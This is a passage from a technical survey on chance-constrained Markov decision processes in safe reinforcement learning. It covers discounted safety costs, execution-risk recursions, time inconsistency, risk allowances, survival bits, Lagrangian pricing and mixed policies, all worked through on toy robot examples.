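| 1 | The expected discounted sum of safety costs |
| 2 | The expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states |
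| 3 | The probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state |
| 4 | The expected safety cost at each step, with a separate threshold for each step |
| 5 | The discounted sum of safety costs, with probability 1 |
| 6 | The safety cost at each step, with probability 1 and the same threshold throughout |
| 7 | The safety cost at each step, with probability 1 and a separate threshold for each step |

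Problem 3 is the joint chance constraint. Problem 4 becomes an individual chance constraint when the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, because the expected cost at a step is then the probability of being in an unsafe state at that step.

The survey relates these problems in two main ways. One kind of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind permits exactly the same policies. A constraint is a conservative approximation of another if every policy it permits also satisfies the other. Problem 2 can be transformed into Problem 1 by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe state and 0 to every other state. Without discounting, Problem 2 is also a conservative approximation of Problem 3, by Boole's inequality.

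Wachi and colleagues also state that Problem 1 can be transformed into Problem 4, and Problem 5 into Problem 7. They conclude that Problems 4 and 7, which limit the cost at each step separately, are at least as general as Problems 1 and 5, respectively. The proof uses the remaining safety budget, which is the threshold minus the costs so far, rescaled for discounting. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the threshold exactly when the cost at every step stays within the budget remaining at that step.

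For Problem 1, however, the step thresholds in this proof are expected remaining budgets, which depend on the policy, so a designer cannot set them in advance. Fixed thresholds cannot replace them. Suppose the slipping robot may have at most 0.1 expected slips. This limit permits fast-slow-slow and slow-slow-fast but forbids fast-slow-fast, which has 0.2 expected slips. Fast-slow-fast matches fast-slow-slow on the first two moves, and on the third it takes the same action from the same state as slow-slow-fast. Any fixed limits on separate steps that permit the first two schedules therefore also permit fast-slow-fast. The claimed transformation works only if the thresholds may change with the policy, so an algorithm built for fixed thresholds cannot use it directly.

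In the transformation of Problem 5 into Problem 7, the thresholds depend on the costs incurred so far. An agent can observe those costs, so it can calculate its threshold at each step if it keeps track of its remaining budget.

### Discounting the safety cost

The conservative approximation above uses an undiscounted count of violations, but learning algorithms usually discount safety costs along with rewards. If both have the same discount factor, the reward minus the penalty is a single discounted sum, and ordinary methods apply. If only the reward is discounted, a violation at step t subtracts λ from the objective, while a unit of reward adds only γᵗ. The penalty therefore grows relative to the reward over time, and the best policy may have to change as it does. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* handles this by storing the current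 discount weight in the state.

Discounting the violations weakens the guarantee. Let H be the expected discounted number of violations in a task without end,

H = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ ∉ S)], for t = 1, 2, 3, …

Every violation in the first T steps has a weight of at least γᵀ, and later violations can only add to H. Therefore

H ≥ γᵀ × E[number of violations in the first T steps] ≥ γᵀ × P(failure within T steps),

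and dividing by γᵀ gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ H/γᵀ.

Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most δ requires lowering the limit on H from δ to δγᵀ. Paternain and colleagues proved an equivalent result in 2019. With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, γᵀ is about 0.366 and the limit is about 0.037. If T is 500 instead, the limit is about 0.00066.

If the designer leaves the limit at 0.1, the inequality guarantees only that the failure probability over 100 steps is at most 0.1/0.366, or about 27.3%. A policy reaches this bound if its only risk is a 27.3% chance of a violation at step 100, because its discounted count is then 0.1. The discounted limit also restricts late failures less than early ones. With a limit of 0.037, a policy that can fail only at the first step may have a failure probability of about 3.7%, compared with 10% for a policy that can fail only at step 100. An agent can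 therefore gain by postponing its risks, even if a late crash does as much damage as an early one.

A limit of H ≤ δ does guarantee a failure probability of at most δ over an episode of random length. Paternain and colleagues point out that a discounted problem is equivalent to one that ends at a random time. If the episode continues after each step with probability γ, regardless of what the agent does, then step t takes place with probability γᵗ, and H is the expected undiscounted number of violations before the end. The failure probability can't exceed this expected number. With γ = 0.99, the average episode lasts about 100 steps, but many end much earlier, so this guarantee is weaker than the same guarantee over a fixed 100 steps.

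Mestres and colleagues use a discounted cost in their robot experiments because they found that it works better in practice, and they calculate how much this weakens the safety guarantee. They divide δ equally among the time steps and discount each share. For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, this allows a discounted cost of about 0.063, which guarantees a failure probability of at most about 17%. To bring that bound back down to 10%, they give a tighter constraint with a total allowance of δγᵀ.

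### A theorem without a number

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) state a more optimistic result in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their constraint requires that, from every safe state, the agent stays safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. By their Theorem 5, under certain continuity and compactness conditions, there exist a large enough γ and a small enough T such that this constraint holds whenever H ≤ δ from every state. The limit on H stays at δ, but the theorem does not give values for γ and T.

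The inequality in the previous subsection would guarantee only δ/γᵀ, which is greater than δ whenever γ is below 1. The proof closes this gap by means of the violations after step T. Let M be the undiscounted expected number of violations in the first T steps. By Boole's inequality, M is at least the failure probability, so it is enough to show that H ≥ M for every policy and every starting state. The difference H − M has two parts:

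- The discounted violations after step T increase it.
- The amount that discounting removes from the first T steps reduces it.

Raising γ and lowering T makes the first part larger and the second smaller. The proof rests on the claim that the first part is positive for every policy and state, and then uses compactness to find a single γ and T that work for all of them. But the theorem's conditions do not imply that violations continue after step T.

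Suppose a policy can choose the probability p of a violation at the first step and is safe from then on. Then H = γp. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the choice p = 0.101 satisfies the limit on H, because 0.99 × 0.101 is just under 0.1, yet the policy fails with probability 10.1%. So the failure probability can exceed δ even for T = 1, the shortest possible horizon. The same is true of p = δ/γ however close γ is to 1, as long as it is below 1. The excess is tiny here but grows with T, and in the earlier example the failure probability reaches 27.3%.

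The theorem's conclusion does hold for policies whose violations recur steadily. If the probability of a violation is p at every step, then H = pγ/(1 − γ) and M = Tp. For γ = 0.99, H is 99p, so H is at least M for horizons T of up to 99 steps. This may describe a robot that regularly brushes against obstacles, but not one whose main danger is a single difficult manoeuvre near the start.

Shen and colleagues also ran simulated navigation tasks, in which policies with the same expected cumulative safety had a higher probability of violation for larger T. They take this as support for the theorem. However, under any policy, the probability of at least one violation cannot decrease as the window gets longer, so the result does not test whether H ≤ δ is strict enough. The limit δγᵀ is stricter, but it requires no assumption about what happens after step T.

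## Recursions for the probability of staying safe and for the remaining risk allowance

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the joint failure probability of a policy exactly, without using expected costs. The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode, like the Bellman equation, and gives one number for each state and time. Finding the best policy within a risk bound is harder, because the actions allowed in a state depend on how much of the permitted risk is left when the agent reaches it.

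### The safety of a given policy

Take a Markov policy that chooses action πₜ(s) in state s after t moves. Let Wₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is safe in s and stays safe until the end of the episode. Schmid and colleagues compute it with the recursion

W_T(s) = 1(s),

Wₜ(s) = 1(s) × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, πₜ(s)) Wₜ₊₁(s′),

where 1(s) is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. The recursion follows from the product form of the joint constraint. Once the agent is in s, the first factor of the product is simply 1(s), and by the Markov assumption the average of the remaining factors depends only on the next state.

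For the crashing robot on the schedule slow-fast-fast, the running state has value 1 after the last move and the crashed state has value 0. The third move is fast, so W₂ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for a running robot. The second is also fast, so W₁ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the slow first move leaves W₀ at 0.81. The failure probability is 1 − W₀ = 0.19, as before.

The factor 1(s) matters more for the slipping robot. The robot can return to its path on the move after a slip, but the episode has already failed, so the off-path state has value 0 at every time. If the robot always goes fast, the values on the path are 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. Without the factor, the recursion would give 0.9, which is only the probability of being on the path at the end.

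This calculation does not need to track earlier slips, because a Markov policy does not depend on them. It gives the joint risk of about 10.8% found earlier for the Markov copy of the slipping robot's policy with memory.

### The safest policy and the feasibility test

To find the highest achievable safety probability W\*, replace the policy's action with the best one:

W\*ₜ(s) = 1(s) × maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W\*ₜ₊₁(s′), with W\*_T(s) = 1(s).

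Policies that use memory or randomization cannot improve on this, for the same reason as in the unconstrained reward problem. A joint constraint with bound δ is therefore feasible from the initial state s₀ exactly when 1 − W\*₀(s₀) ≤ δ. Schmid and colleagues use the same recursion for continuous states and actions. In that setting, a best action exists if the set of actions is compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action.

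Both robots can achieve a safety probability of 1 by always going slowly, so every bound is feasible for them. The test is more informative for the robot that has to travel four metres in three moves. In this reach-avoid task, arrival has value 1, and a crash or running out of moves has value 0. With one move left, the robot succeeds with probability 1 if it has one metre to go and 0.9 if it has two. With two moves left, it succeeds with probability 1 if it has two metres to go and 0.9 if it has three. At the start, a slow move leaves three metres and a success probability of 0.9. A fast move leaves two metres and also gives a success probability of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. We can therefore conclude from the recursion, without listing any schedules, that no bound below 10% is feasible.

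### Execution risk, and states the agent cannot see

The same recursion can run on the probability of failure. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, call the probability that the agent will still fail from its present position the execution risk. Write eₜ(s) for the execution risk in a safe state s, and c(s, a) for the probability that action a leads straight to an unsafe state. Then e_T(s) = 0 and

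eₜ(s) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) eₜ₊₁(s′),

where a is the policy's action and the sum runs over the safe successors only. The agent either fails on the next move, or survives it and fails later. Leaving out the unsafe successors ensures that each failed episode counts once.

Ayton and Williams took the term from work on agents that cannot see their state directly. Such an agent has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with each observation. The model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A violation may then go unnoticed, so the execution risk must include the probability r that the agent is already in an unsafe state:

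execution risk now = r + (1 − r) × average execution risk at the next step.

*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives a recursion of this form for automated driving, where each state has its own collision probability. The derivation assumes that learning the present state is safe does not change the probabilities of the next state. When states are hidden, this information usually does change them, so the average on the right-hand side must start from a belief conditioned on the agent being safe now.

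Suppose a robot in the dark is off its path, which counts as a violation, with probability 0.1. If it is off the path, it will still be off after its next move with probability 0.5. If it is on the path, the next move is safe. The true probability of a violation now or after the next move is 0.1, because the robot can be off the path after the move only if it is off the path now. Using the belief without conditioning on the robot being safe now gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after the next move and a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The expected number of violations is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

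Earlier work on constrained POMDPs limited expected quantities like the last of these. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* places Undurti and How's *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs* (2010) in this group. Undurti and How planned for teams of human and robot first responders in a city. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, instead derived execution risk systematically for POMDPs and built a search algorithm on it. The algorithm searches forward through a tree of possible actions and observations, using an estimate of the risk that is never too high. If this estimate exceeds what the constraint allows, the algorithm can discard the branch without exploring it. We can get such an estimate from the safest-policy recursion by assuming that the agent can see its state and averaging 1 − W\* over its belief. Extra information cannot increase the smallest achievable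 risk, so the result is never too high. Santana and colleagues tested their algorithm on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents.

### Starting the count afresh

These recursions evaluate only safety. A small example shows why a designer cannot also maximise reward by applying the ordinary Bellman equation and allowing in each state only those actions whose execution risk is within the bound.

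An agent starts in state A, where it has no choice. With probability 0.05 it fails, which ends the episode, and otherwise it moves to state B. At B it takes one last action:

- The risky action earns 1 and fails with probability 0.1.
- The cautious action earns 0 and never fails.

The risk bound is 10%, counted from A. If the agent takes the risky action at B with probability q, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1q, which is at most 0.1 when q is at most 0.05/0.095, or about 0.526. The move from A uses 5 of the 10 percentage points. The remaining 5 apply only to the 95% of episodes that reach B, so the risk allowance there is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.26%. With q at its limit, the expected reward is 0.95 × 0.526 = 0.5.

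An agent that applies the full 10% bound again at B always takes the risky action there, because that action's risk is exactly 10%. Its expected reward rises to 0.95, but its total risk from A is 0.05 + 0.095 = 14.5%, which exceeds the bound.

Applying the same bound in every state can also leave the Bellman equation without a solution. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example with two states between a hazard on the left and a goal on the right. Every step costs 1, so the agent prefers short episodes, even those that end at the hazard. In the first state, it can choose left or right, and it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first. The failure probability may be at most 0.85.

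An agent that always heads left fails with probability 89%, which is too high, but one that heads left once and right on every later visit fails with probability 82%, which is acceptable. Suppose a learning algorithm's current policy is to head right. It evaluates heading left on the assumption that the agent will head right afterwards, gets 82%, and switches to heading left. The agent will now head left on later visits too, which raises the risk to 89%, so the algorithm switches back. It alternates between the two policies forever. Lee and colleagues prevent this by keeping every earlier test in force, so an action that fails one remains forbidden.

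### Time inconsistency

The A–B example is time-inconsistent. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) defines a family of problems solved one after another as time-consistent if the strategies optimal in the first problem remain optimal in the later ones. Here, the best plan at A is to take the risky action at B with probability 0.526, but the best plan at B under the same 10% bound is to always take it.

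Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found the same conflict in an infinite-horizon CMDP. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his numerical example. The expected long-run share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125. Half of all episodes enter a part of the system where this share is 0.2, whatever the agent does. The other half reach a state y, where the agent can choose a reward of 20 per step with a share of 0.1, or a reward of 10 per step with a smaller share. The higher-reward option meets the limit when evaluated from y alone, but from the start it gives an average share of (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit.

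Haviv concluded that the constraint has the wrong form and recommended a limit that must hold in every episode rather than on average. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy could satisfy such a limit in this example, since half of all episodes have a share of 0.2. They show that a version of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit is updated during the episode. On arrival at y, the remaining limit is 0.05, because (0.2 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125, and the original plan is optimal for that limit.

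They are not entirely happy with this solution either. In another of their examples, a person has a small chance of winning a lottery, and the constraint limits how often the person is broke. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the limit counted from the start allows a winner to squander everything, because winning is so rare that it barely affects the average. Chance constraints behave in the same way. If the agent reaches a state in 1% of episodes and always fails there, that adds only one percentage point to the overall risk.

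Shapiro (2009), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, argued that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. By this standard, the chance that the agent could have failed at A should not make it more careful at B. But the 10% limit applies to all episodes that start at A, including those that fail there, so the agent can meet it only by taking those failures into account.

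Besides sometimes making the agent bolder, solving the problem again at each step can leave it certainly worse off, as Osogami and Morimura showed in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (2012) and again in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (2015). In the 2015 version, a traveller wants to get from A to C as quickly as possible on average, with a variance of at most 360 squared minutes. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller learns which at the first junction. The best plan is to go to junction B′, then continue through junction B if traffic is normal, or straight to C if it is busy. This takes 71.2 minutes on average, with a variance of 358.5.

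Now suppose the traveller reaches B′, finds the traffic busy and solves the problem again. From there, the direct road has a variance of over 1,000, so the traveller must go through B. The best route in normal traffic also goes through B. The traveller therefore always drives from A to B′ to B to C, which takes exactly five minutes longer than driving from A to B to C. This route also breaks the original limit, because its variance calculated at A is 576.

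Osogami and Morimura state that, when the objective is an expected reward, solving again should be harmless if every policy that satisfies the constraint now also satisfies it in every state it can reach later. Chance constraints generally lack this property, and one remedy they propose is to require the limit in every reachable state from the outset. The A–B example shows that this is not sufficient. If the 10% limit applies at both A and B and counts only failures still to come, every policy that meets it at A also meets it at B, where its risk is at most 5.26%, yet the best plan still changes on arrival at B. Osogami and Morimura prove that a better continuation from the later state would also improve the objective at the earlier one, but they do not check that this continuation meets the earlier constraint. This omission does not matter for a hard limit, such as a maximum possible cost,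 because the earlier constraint holds whenever all the later ones do.

### Carrying the allowance in the state

The agent can avoid the inconsistency by keeping track of its remaining allowance. Let Uₜ(s, δ) be the largest expected reward it can still earn from state s after t moves if its execution risk may be at most δ. The agent now chooses an action a and also an allowance δ′(s′) for each possible next state:

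Uₜ(s, δ) = max [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Uₜ₊₁(s′, δ′(s′)) ],

where the maximum is over all choices that satisfy

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) δ′(s′) ≤ δ, with δ′(s′) = 1 for every unsafe s′.

At the end of the episode, U_T = 0. A safe successor's allowance can range from its smallest achievable risk, 1 − W\*ₜ₊₁(s′), to 1. If no choice satisfies the inequality, no policy can meet the bound δ from s. An allowance of 1 imposes no restriction, so after a failure the agent maximises its remaining reward.

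*Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) proves a more general version for costs. It covers any risk measure that compounds consistently from one step to the next, including the ordinary expectation needed here. For dynamic programming with limits on expected costs, it cites *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006).

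In the A–B example, the failed state has an allowance of 1, so the inequality at A is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × δ′(B) ≤ 0.1. The largest allowance at B is therefore 5.26%, as calculated earlier. An agent that re-solves its problem at B with this allowance, instead of the original 10%, arrives at the same plan.

The recursion also recovers the best policy for the slipping robot under a joint constraint of 10%. If the first move is fast, the robot's allowance is 1 after a slip. This uses the full 10%, so its allowance is 0 if it stays on the path. The robot then goes fast if it slipped and slowly if it stayed on the path, which gives the expected reward of 5.4 found earlier. A robot that has slipped and recovered is in the same physical state as one that never slipped, but its allowance is 1 instead of 0. The allowance therefore also records whether the episode has failed, as the survival bit does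 in the next section.

A simpler method is to subtract each risk from the budget as the agent takes it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) describes a planner that does this and switches to a prepared emergency plan if the budget becomes too small. At B, subtraction leaves 10% − 5% = 5% instead of 5.26%. The total risk is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, so the constraint holds, but at least 0.25 percentage points of the permitted 10% go unused.

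### Why the recursion is correct

Both halves of the proof rely on the fact that the execution risk in a state is the average of the execution risks in its successors, with failed states counted as 1.

For the first half, suppose an action and a set of allowances satisfy the inequality. The agent can take that action and then follow the best policy with a risk of at most δ′(s′) from whichever state s′ it reaches. Its total risk is at most the average of the allowances, which is at most δ. This policy is therefore permitted, and it earns the amount in square brackets, so Uₜ(s, δ) is at least the right-hand side.

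Conversely, any policy with a risk of at most δ from s has some execution risk in each successor after its first action. If we use those risks as the allowances, they satisfy the inequality, because their average is the policy's total risk. From each successor, the policy earns at most Uₜ₊₁(s′, δ′(s′)), the largest reward available at that level of risk. Therefore, no permitted policy can earn more than the right-hand side.

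The best policy may depend on the past, but only through the remaining risk allowance. Chow and Pavone note that the policy is Markov once the state includes this allowance. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) calls the enlarged problem an augmented MDP.

As written, the recursion picks one action for each state and allowance. In the A–B example, the agent would have to be cautious and earn nothing, because its 5.26% allowance is less than the 10% that the risky action needs. Randomization lets the agent split the allowance. At B, it takes the risky action with probability 0.526, using an allowance of 10%, and is otherwise cautious, with an allowance of 0. The average allowance is still 5.26%, and the expected reward from A is 0.5. Chow and Pavone consider only deterministic policies. So did Santana and colleagues, although *Expectation Optimization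 with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes that they recognised that randomized policies are more powerful.

### What the recursion costs

The allowance can be any number between 0 and 1, so including it in the state makes a finite table of states infinite, and a computer has to round. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (2015) solves Chow and Pavone's equation on a grid of evenly spaced thresholds. Rounding allowances down keeps the guarantee but can sharply reduce the value of deterministic policies, which may jump as the allowance changes. At B, for example, lowering the allowance from 10% to 9.9% reduces the value from 1 to 0.

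The greater difficulty is choosing an allowance for each successor. The A–B example required no such choice because A has only one safe successor. Suppose instead that the 95% of episodes that survive the first move are divided equally between B and a third state, C, where a risky action also fails with probability 0.1 but earns 2. If both states receive an allowance of 5.26%, the agent takes the risky action in each with probability 0.526 and earns 0.75 on average. It earns more if C receives the full 10% it needs, which uses 0.475 × 0.1 = 4.75 percentage points, and B receives the remaining allowance of about 0.53%. The total risk is still 10%, but the expected reward rises to 0.975. How often the agent may take the risky action at B therefore depends on the reward available at C, even though no episode visits both states.

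With ten successors and a grid of 101 allowances, there are 101¹⁰, or more than 10²⁰, ways to assign allowances for a single action in a single state. An algorithm can avoid trying them all by handling the successors one at a time, as in a knapsack problem, but this requires further rounding. Chow and Pavone treat the choice as an optimization problem over one number per state, and warn that the problem can be large and is not convex in general. They also need to run a separate recursion first to find the smallest feasible threshold in each state. In 2022, Wang and Gros proposed enlarging the state with a function instead. They worked through a one-dimensional system with two moves by hand, but Schmid and colleagues consider the method computationally challenging for larger problems.

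Ayton and Williams replace allowances with a condition on each complete history without a failure. For such a history, let p be the product of the probabilities of surviving each action. If (1 − p)/p is at most δ for every such history that a policy can produce, then the policy's failure probability is at most δ. Their algorithm can check each history without knowing the rest of the policy. In the A–B example, the history with the risky action has p = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and (1 − p)/p is about 0.17, so the algorithm rules that action out.

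The condition is stricter than the constraint. For the crashing robot on slow-fast-fast, p is 0.81 and (1 − p)/p is about 0.235, so the algorithm would reject this schedule under a bound of 0.2, although the schedule's true risk is 0.19. The robot would have to use slow-slow-fast, with an expected reward of 5 instead of 6.7. On problems small enough to solve exactly, Ayton and Williams found an average loss of only a few percent. Their algorithm ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state, and took three minutes to find a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states.

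Randomization makes the exact problem easier because the best reward then rises without jumps as the allowance grows, at a rate that never increases. In the three-state example, each percentage point of failure probability adds 0.2 to the reward at C and 0.1 at B, so C should receive risk first. An agent that knows the right penalty for failure, the multiplier λ of the next section, can decide in each state whether a risky action's extra reward outweighs the penalty for its added risk, without dividing an allowance among states.

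## Solving the joint constraint exactly with one remembered bit and a price on failure

In the example with states B and C, the right price for a failure is 10. In either state, the risky action adds 0.1 to the probability of failure, so it carries a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. At C the action earns 2, so the agent takes it. At B it earns 1, so the agent is indifferent and can take it just often enough to reach the 10% bound. With a single price, the allowance doesn't have to be divided between the two states. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues used this idea to build an exact method for joint chance constraints. It adds one bit to the state, instead of an allowance that can take any value between 0 and 1.

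### The survival bit

A price charged once per failed episode depends on the whole path, but only through one yes-or-no fact, and the agent can keep track of that fact as it goes. Let b₀ be 1 if the initial state is safe, and update b after each move:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ × 1(sₜ₊₁).

This is the survival bit. It is 1 while no violation has occurred and 0 for ever after the first one, even if the agent returns to the safe set. At the end of the episode it equals the product of all the safety indicators, so the probability of safety is E[b_T], and the joint constraint becomes

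E[b_T] ≥ 1 − δ.

The pair (s, b) is again the state of an MDP, because action a leads from (s, b) to (s′, b × 1(s′)) with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of earlier history. Researchers in formal verification had already used similar constructions for finite-state systems, where a small automaton tracks whether the path still satisfies a logical specification. Schmid and colleagues extended the analysis to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon.

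### The Bellman equation with a price

Now give the agent a bonus of λ for finishing with b = 1. This amounts to charging λ for a failed episode, apart from a constant. The recursion is

J_T(s, b) = λb,

Jₜ(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Jₜ₊₁(s′, b × 1(s′)) ].

Schmid and colleagues minimise costs, so their version has a minimum in place of the maximum and a terminal cost of ℓ_N(x) − λb, where N is the horizon and ℓ_N(x) is the ordinary cost of ending in state x. For a fixed λ, the problem is unconstrained and has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the time, the state and the bit.

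The slipping robot needs the bit, and we use λ = 23 for it. Once the robot has slipped, it has lost the bonus and goes fast on every remaining move, which is worth 3 with one move left and 6 with two. If it has not slipped, the values are as follows.

| Moves left | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 23 = 24 | 3 + 0.9 × 23 = 23.7 |
| 2 | 1 + 24 = 25 | 3 + 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 3 = 24.9 |
| 3 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 3 + 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 6 = 26.1 |

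The robot therefore makes its first move fast, then goes slowly if it is still on its path and fast if it has slipped. This is the policy found earlier for a joint constraint of 10%, with an expected reward of 5.4.

We can also use the table to prove that no other policy does better under that constraint. Write R for a policy's expected reward and S for its probability of safety. The recursion maximises R + 23S, so every policy has R + 23S ≤ 26.1. If S is at least 0.9, then R is at most 26.1 − 20.7 = 5.4.

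### The crashing robot at two prices

The crashing robot doesn't need the bit. A crashed robot has value 0, and one still running after the last move has value λ. With a risk bound of 0.15, the best single schedule is slow-slow-fast, which earns 5. The next table shows the value of each speed for two choices of λ.

| Moves left | Slow, λ = 18 | Fast, λ = 18 | Slow, λ = 19 | Fast, λ = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
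| 1 | 19 | 19.2 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 20.28 | 21.1 | 21.09 |
| 3 | 21.28 | 21.252 | 22.1 | 21.99 |

Each row is calculated from the larger value in the row above. With two moves left and λ = 18, for instance, slow gives 1 + 19.2 and fast gives 3 + 0.9 × 19.2. A fast move earns 2 more than a slow one but loses a tenth of the robot's future value in expectation, so it is better exactly when that future value is below 20.

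At λ = 18 the robot chooses slow-fast-fast, which fails in 19% of episodes and violates the bound. At λ = 19 it chooses slow-slow-fast, which fails in only 10%. The switch occurs where slow and fast are worth the same with two moves left. If V is the value of a running robot with one move left, this means 1 + V = 3 + 0.9V, so V = 20. Since V = 3 + 0.9λ, the switch is at λ = 17/0.9, or about 18.89. At that λ, slow and fast are both worth 21 with two moves left, and both schedules are worth 22 from the start.

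No price makes the robot choose a single schedule with a 15% risk, because no such schedule exists. But at λ = 18.89 the robot is indifferent between the two schedules, so it may draw one at random before setting out. If it draws slow-fast-fast with probability p, the bound requires

0.19p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.15,

so p = 5/9. The expected reward is 5 + (5/9) × 1.7, or about 5.94, and exactly 15% of episodes fail. The fair coin considered earlier earned 5.85 because it left half a percentage point of the permitted risk unused.

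This mixture is optimal among all policies, including those that use the history or randomize during the run, by the same argument as for the slipping robot. Every policy satisfies R + 18.89S ≤ 22, so if S is at least 0.85, R is at most 22 − 18.89 × 0.85 ≈ 5.94.

### The duality gap and the convex hull

For every price λ, no permitted policy earns more than J(λ) − λ(1 − δ), where J(λ) is the value of the recursion at the start. Minimising this bound over λ is the dual problem. For the crashing robot, the bound is 5.98 at λ = 18, 5.95 at λ = 19, and 5.94 at its minimum. A robot restricted to single schedules earns only 5, so its duality gap is 0.94. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) proves that the gain from mixing policies equals the duality gap, provided that some mixture satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

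Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point, with its failure probability on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. For a given price λ, the recursion finds the highest line of slope λ that touches one of the points. A mixture of two policies lies on the segment between their points, so mixtures fill in the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the points. The best permitted reward is on the upper edge of the hull, directly above δ. That edge consists of corners and the segments between them, so at most two deterministic policies are needed. Schmid and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions as well.

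A mixture of two policies is enough when there is one constraint. With K constraints, Ono and colleagues show that K + 1 policies suffice, so a drone with separate limits on the risk of a collision and the risk of a flat battery might need a mixture of three.

If the upper edge is curved, each point on it belongs to a deterministic policy, and the mixture reduces to that policy. With finitely many states and actions, the edge is made up of straight segments, and mixing is usually necessary unless δ falls on a corner. The slipping robot with δ = 0.1 is such a case.

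Points below the edge can cause trouble for anyone who insists on a deterministic policy. Suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions, with a risk bound of 0.15:

- The cautious action earns 0 and never fails.
- The middle action earns 0.8 and fails with probability 0.1.
- The bold action earns 2 and fails with probability 0.2.

The middle action is the best single action within the bound, but no value of λ selects it. The agent prefers the bold action if λ is below 10 and the cautious one if λ is above 10. At λ = 10, these two are worth the same, and the middle action is worth 0.2 less. A search over λ would therefore find only the cautious action as a deterministic solution, although the middle action earns 0.8. The best mixture takes the bold action three times out of four and earns 1.5.

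### Finding the right price

Safety never falls as the price rises, which makes the search simple. Let λ′ be a higher price than λ, and let R′, S′ and R, S be the reward and safety of the policies that the recursion finds at each. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own price:

R + λS ≥ R′ + λS′,

R′ + λ′S′ ≥ R + λ′S.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ′ − λ)(S′ − S) ≥ 0, so S′ is at least S. The first line then gives R − R′ ≥ λ(S′ − S) ≥ 0, so the reward never rises. In a problem with costs, raising λ never lowers safety or cost.

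Before searching for a price, the designer should check that the safest policy meets the bound, since otherwise no policy can. The designer should also check the policy with the highest reward, because no price is needed if it already meets the bound. For the crashing robot, the safest policy has a safety of 1 and the policy with the highest reward has a safety of 0.729. The required 0.85 lies between them, so the bound is feasible and the search is needed.

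The search can start with λ between 0 and

(largest reward − reward of the safest policy)/(largest safety − required safety).

Schmid and colleagues credit this upper limit to Pfeiffer. At that price, a policy that falls short of the required safety loses more in bonus than it could gain in reward. For the robot, the limit is (8.13 − 3)/(1 − 0.85) = 34.2. The formula fails if the required safety equals the largest achievable safety, because the denominator is then zero. In that case the designer can use a very large price, and the shortfall in safety is at most the difference in reward divided by λ.

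Bisection runs the recursion at the midpoint of the interval, then keeps the half that contains the right price. The steps for the robot are as follows.

| Price tried | Schedule chosen | Safety | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | Fast, fast, fast | 0.729 | 17.1 to 34.2 |
| 25.65 | Slow, slow, slow | 1 | 17.1 to 25.65 |
| 21.38 | Slow, slow, slow | 1 | 17.1 to 21.38 |
| 19.24 | Slow, slow, fast | 0.9 | 17.1 to 19.24 |
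| 18.17 | Slow, fast, fast | 0.81 | 18.17 to 19.24 |

After five runs, the policies at the two ends of the interval are the two that make up the optimal mixture. The algorithm does not have to land on 18.89, where it would have to detect that two actions have exactly the same value.

It does need to know when to stop. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the ends of the interval, S₁ and S₂ the safety of the policies there, and p₂ the share of the safer policy that brings the mixture to exactly the required safety. Schmid and colleagues show that the mixture falls short of the best possible reward by at most

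p₂(1 − p₂)(λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁).

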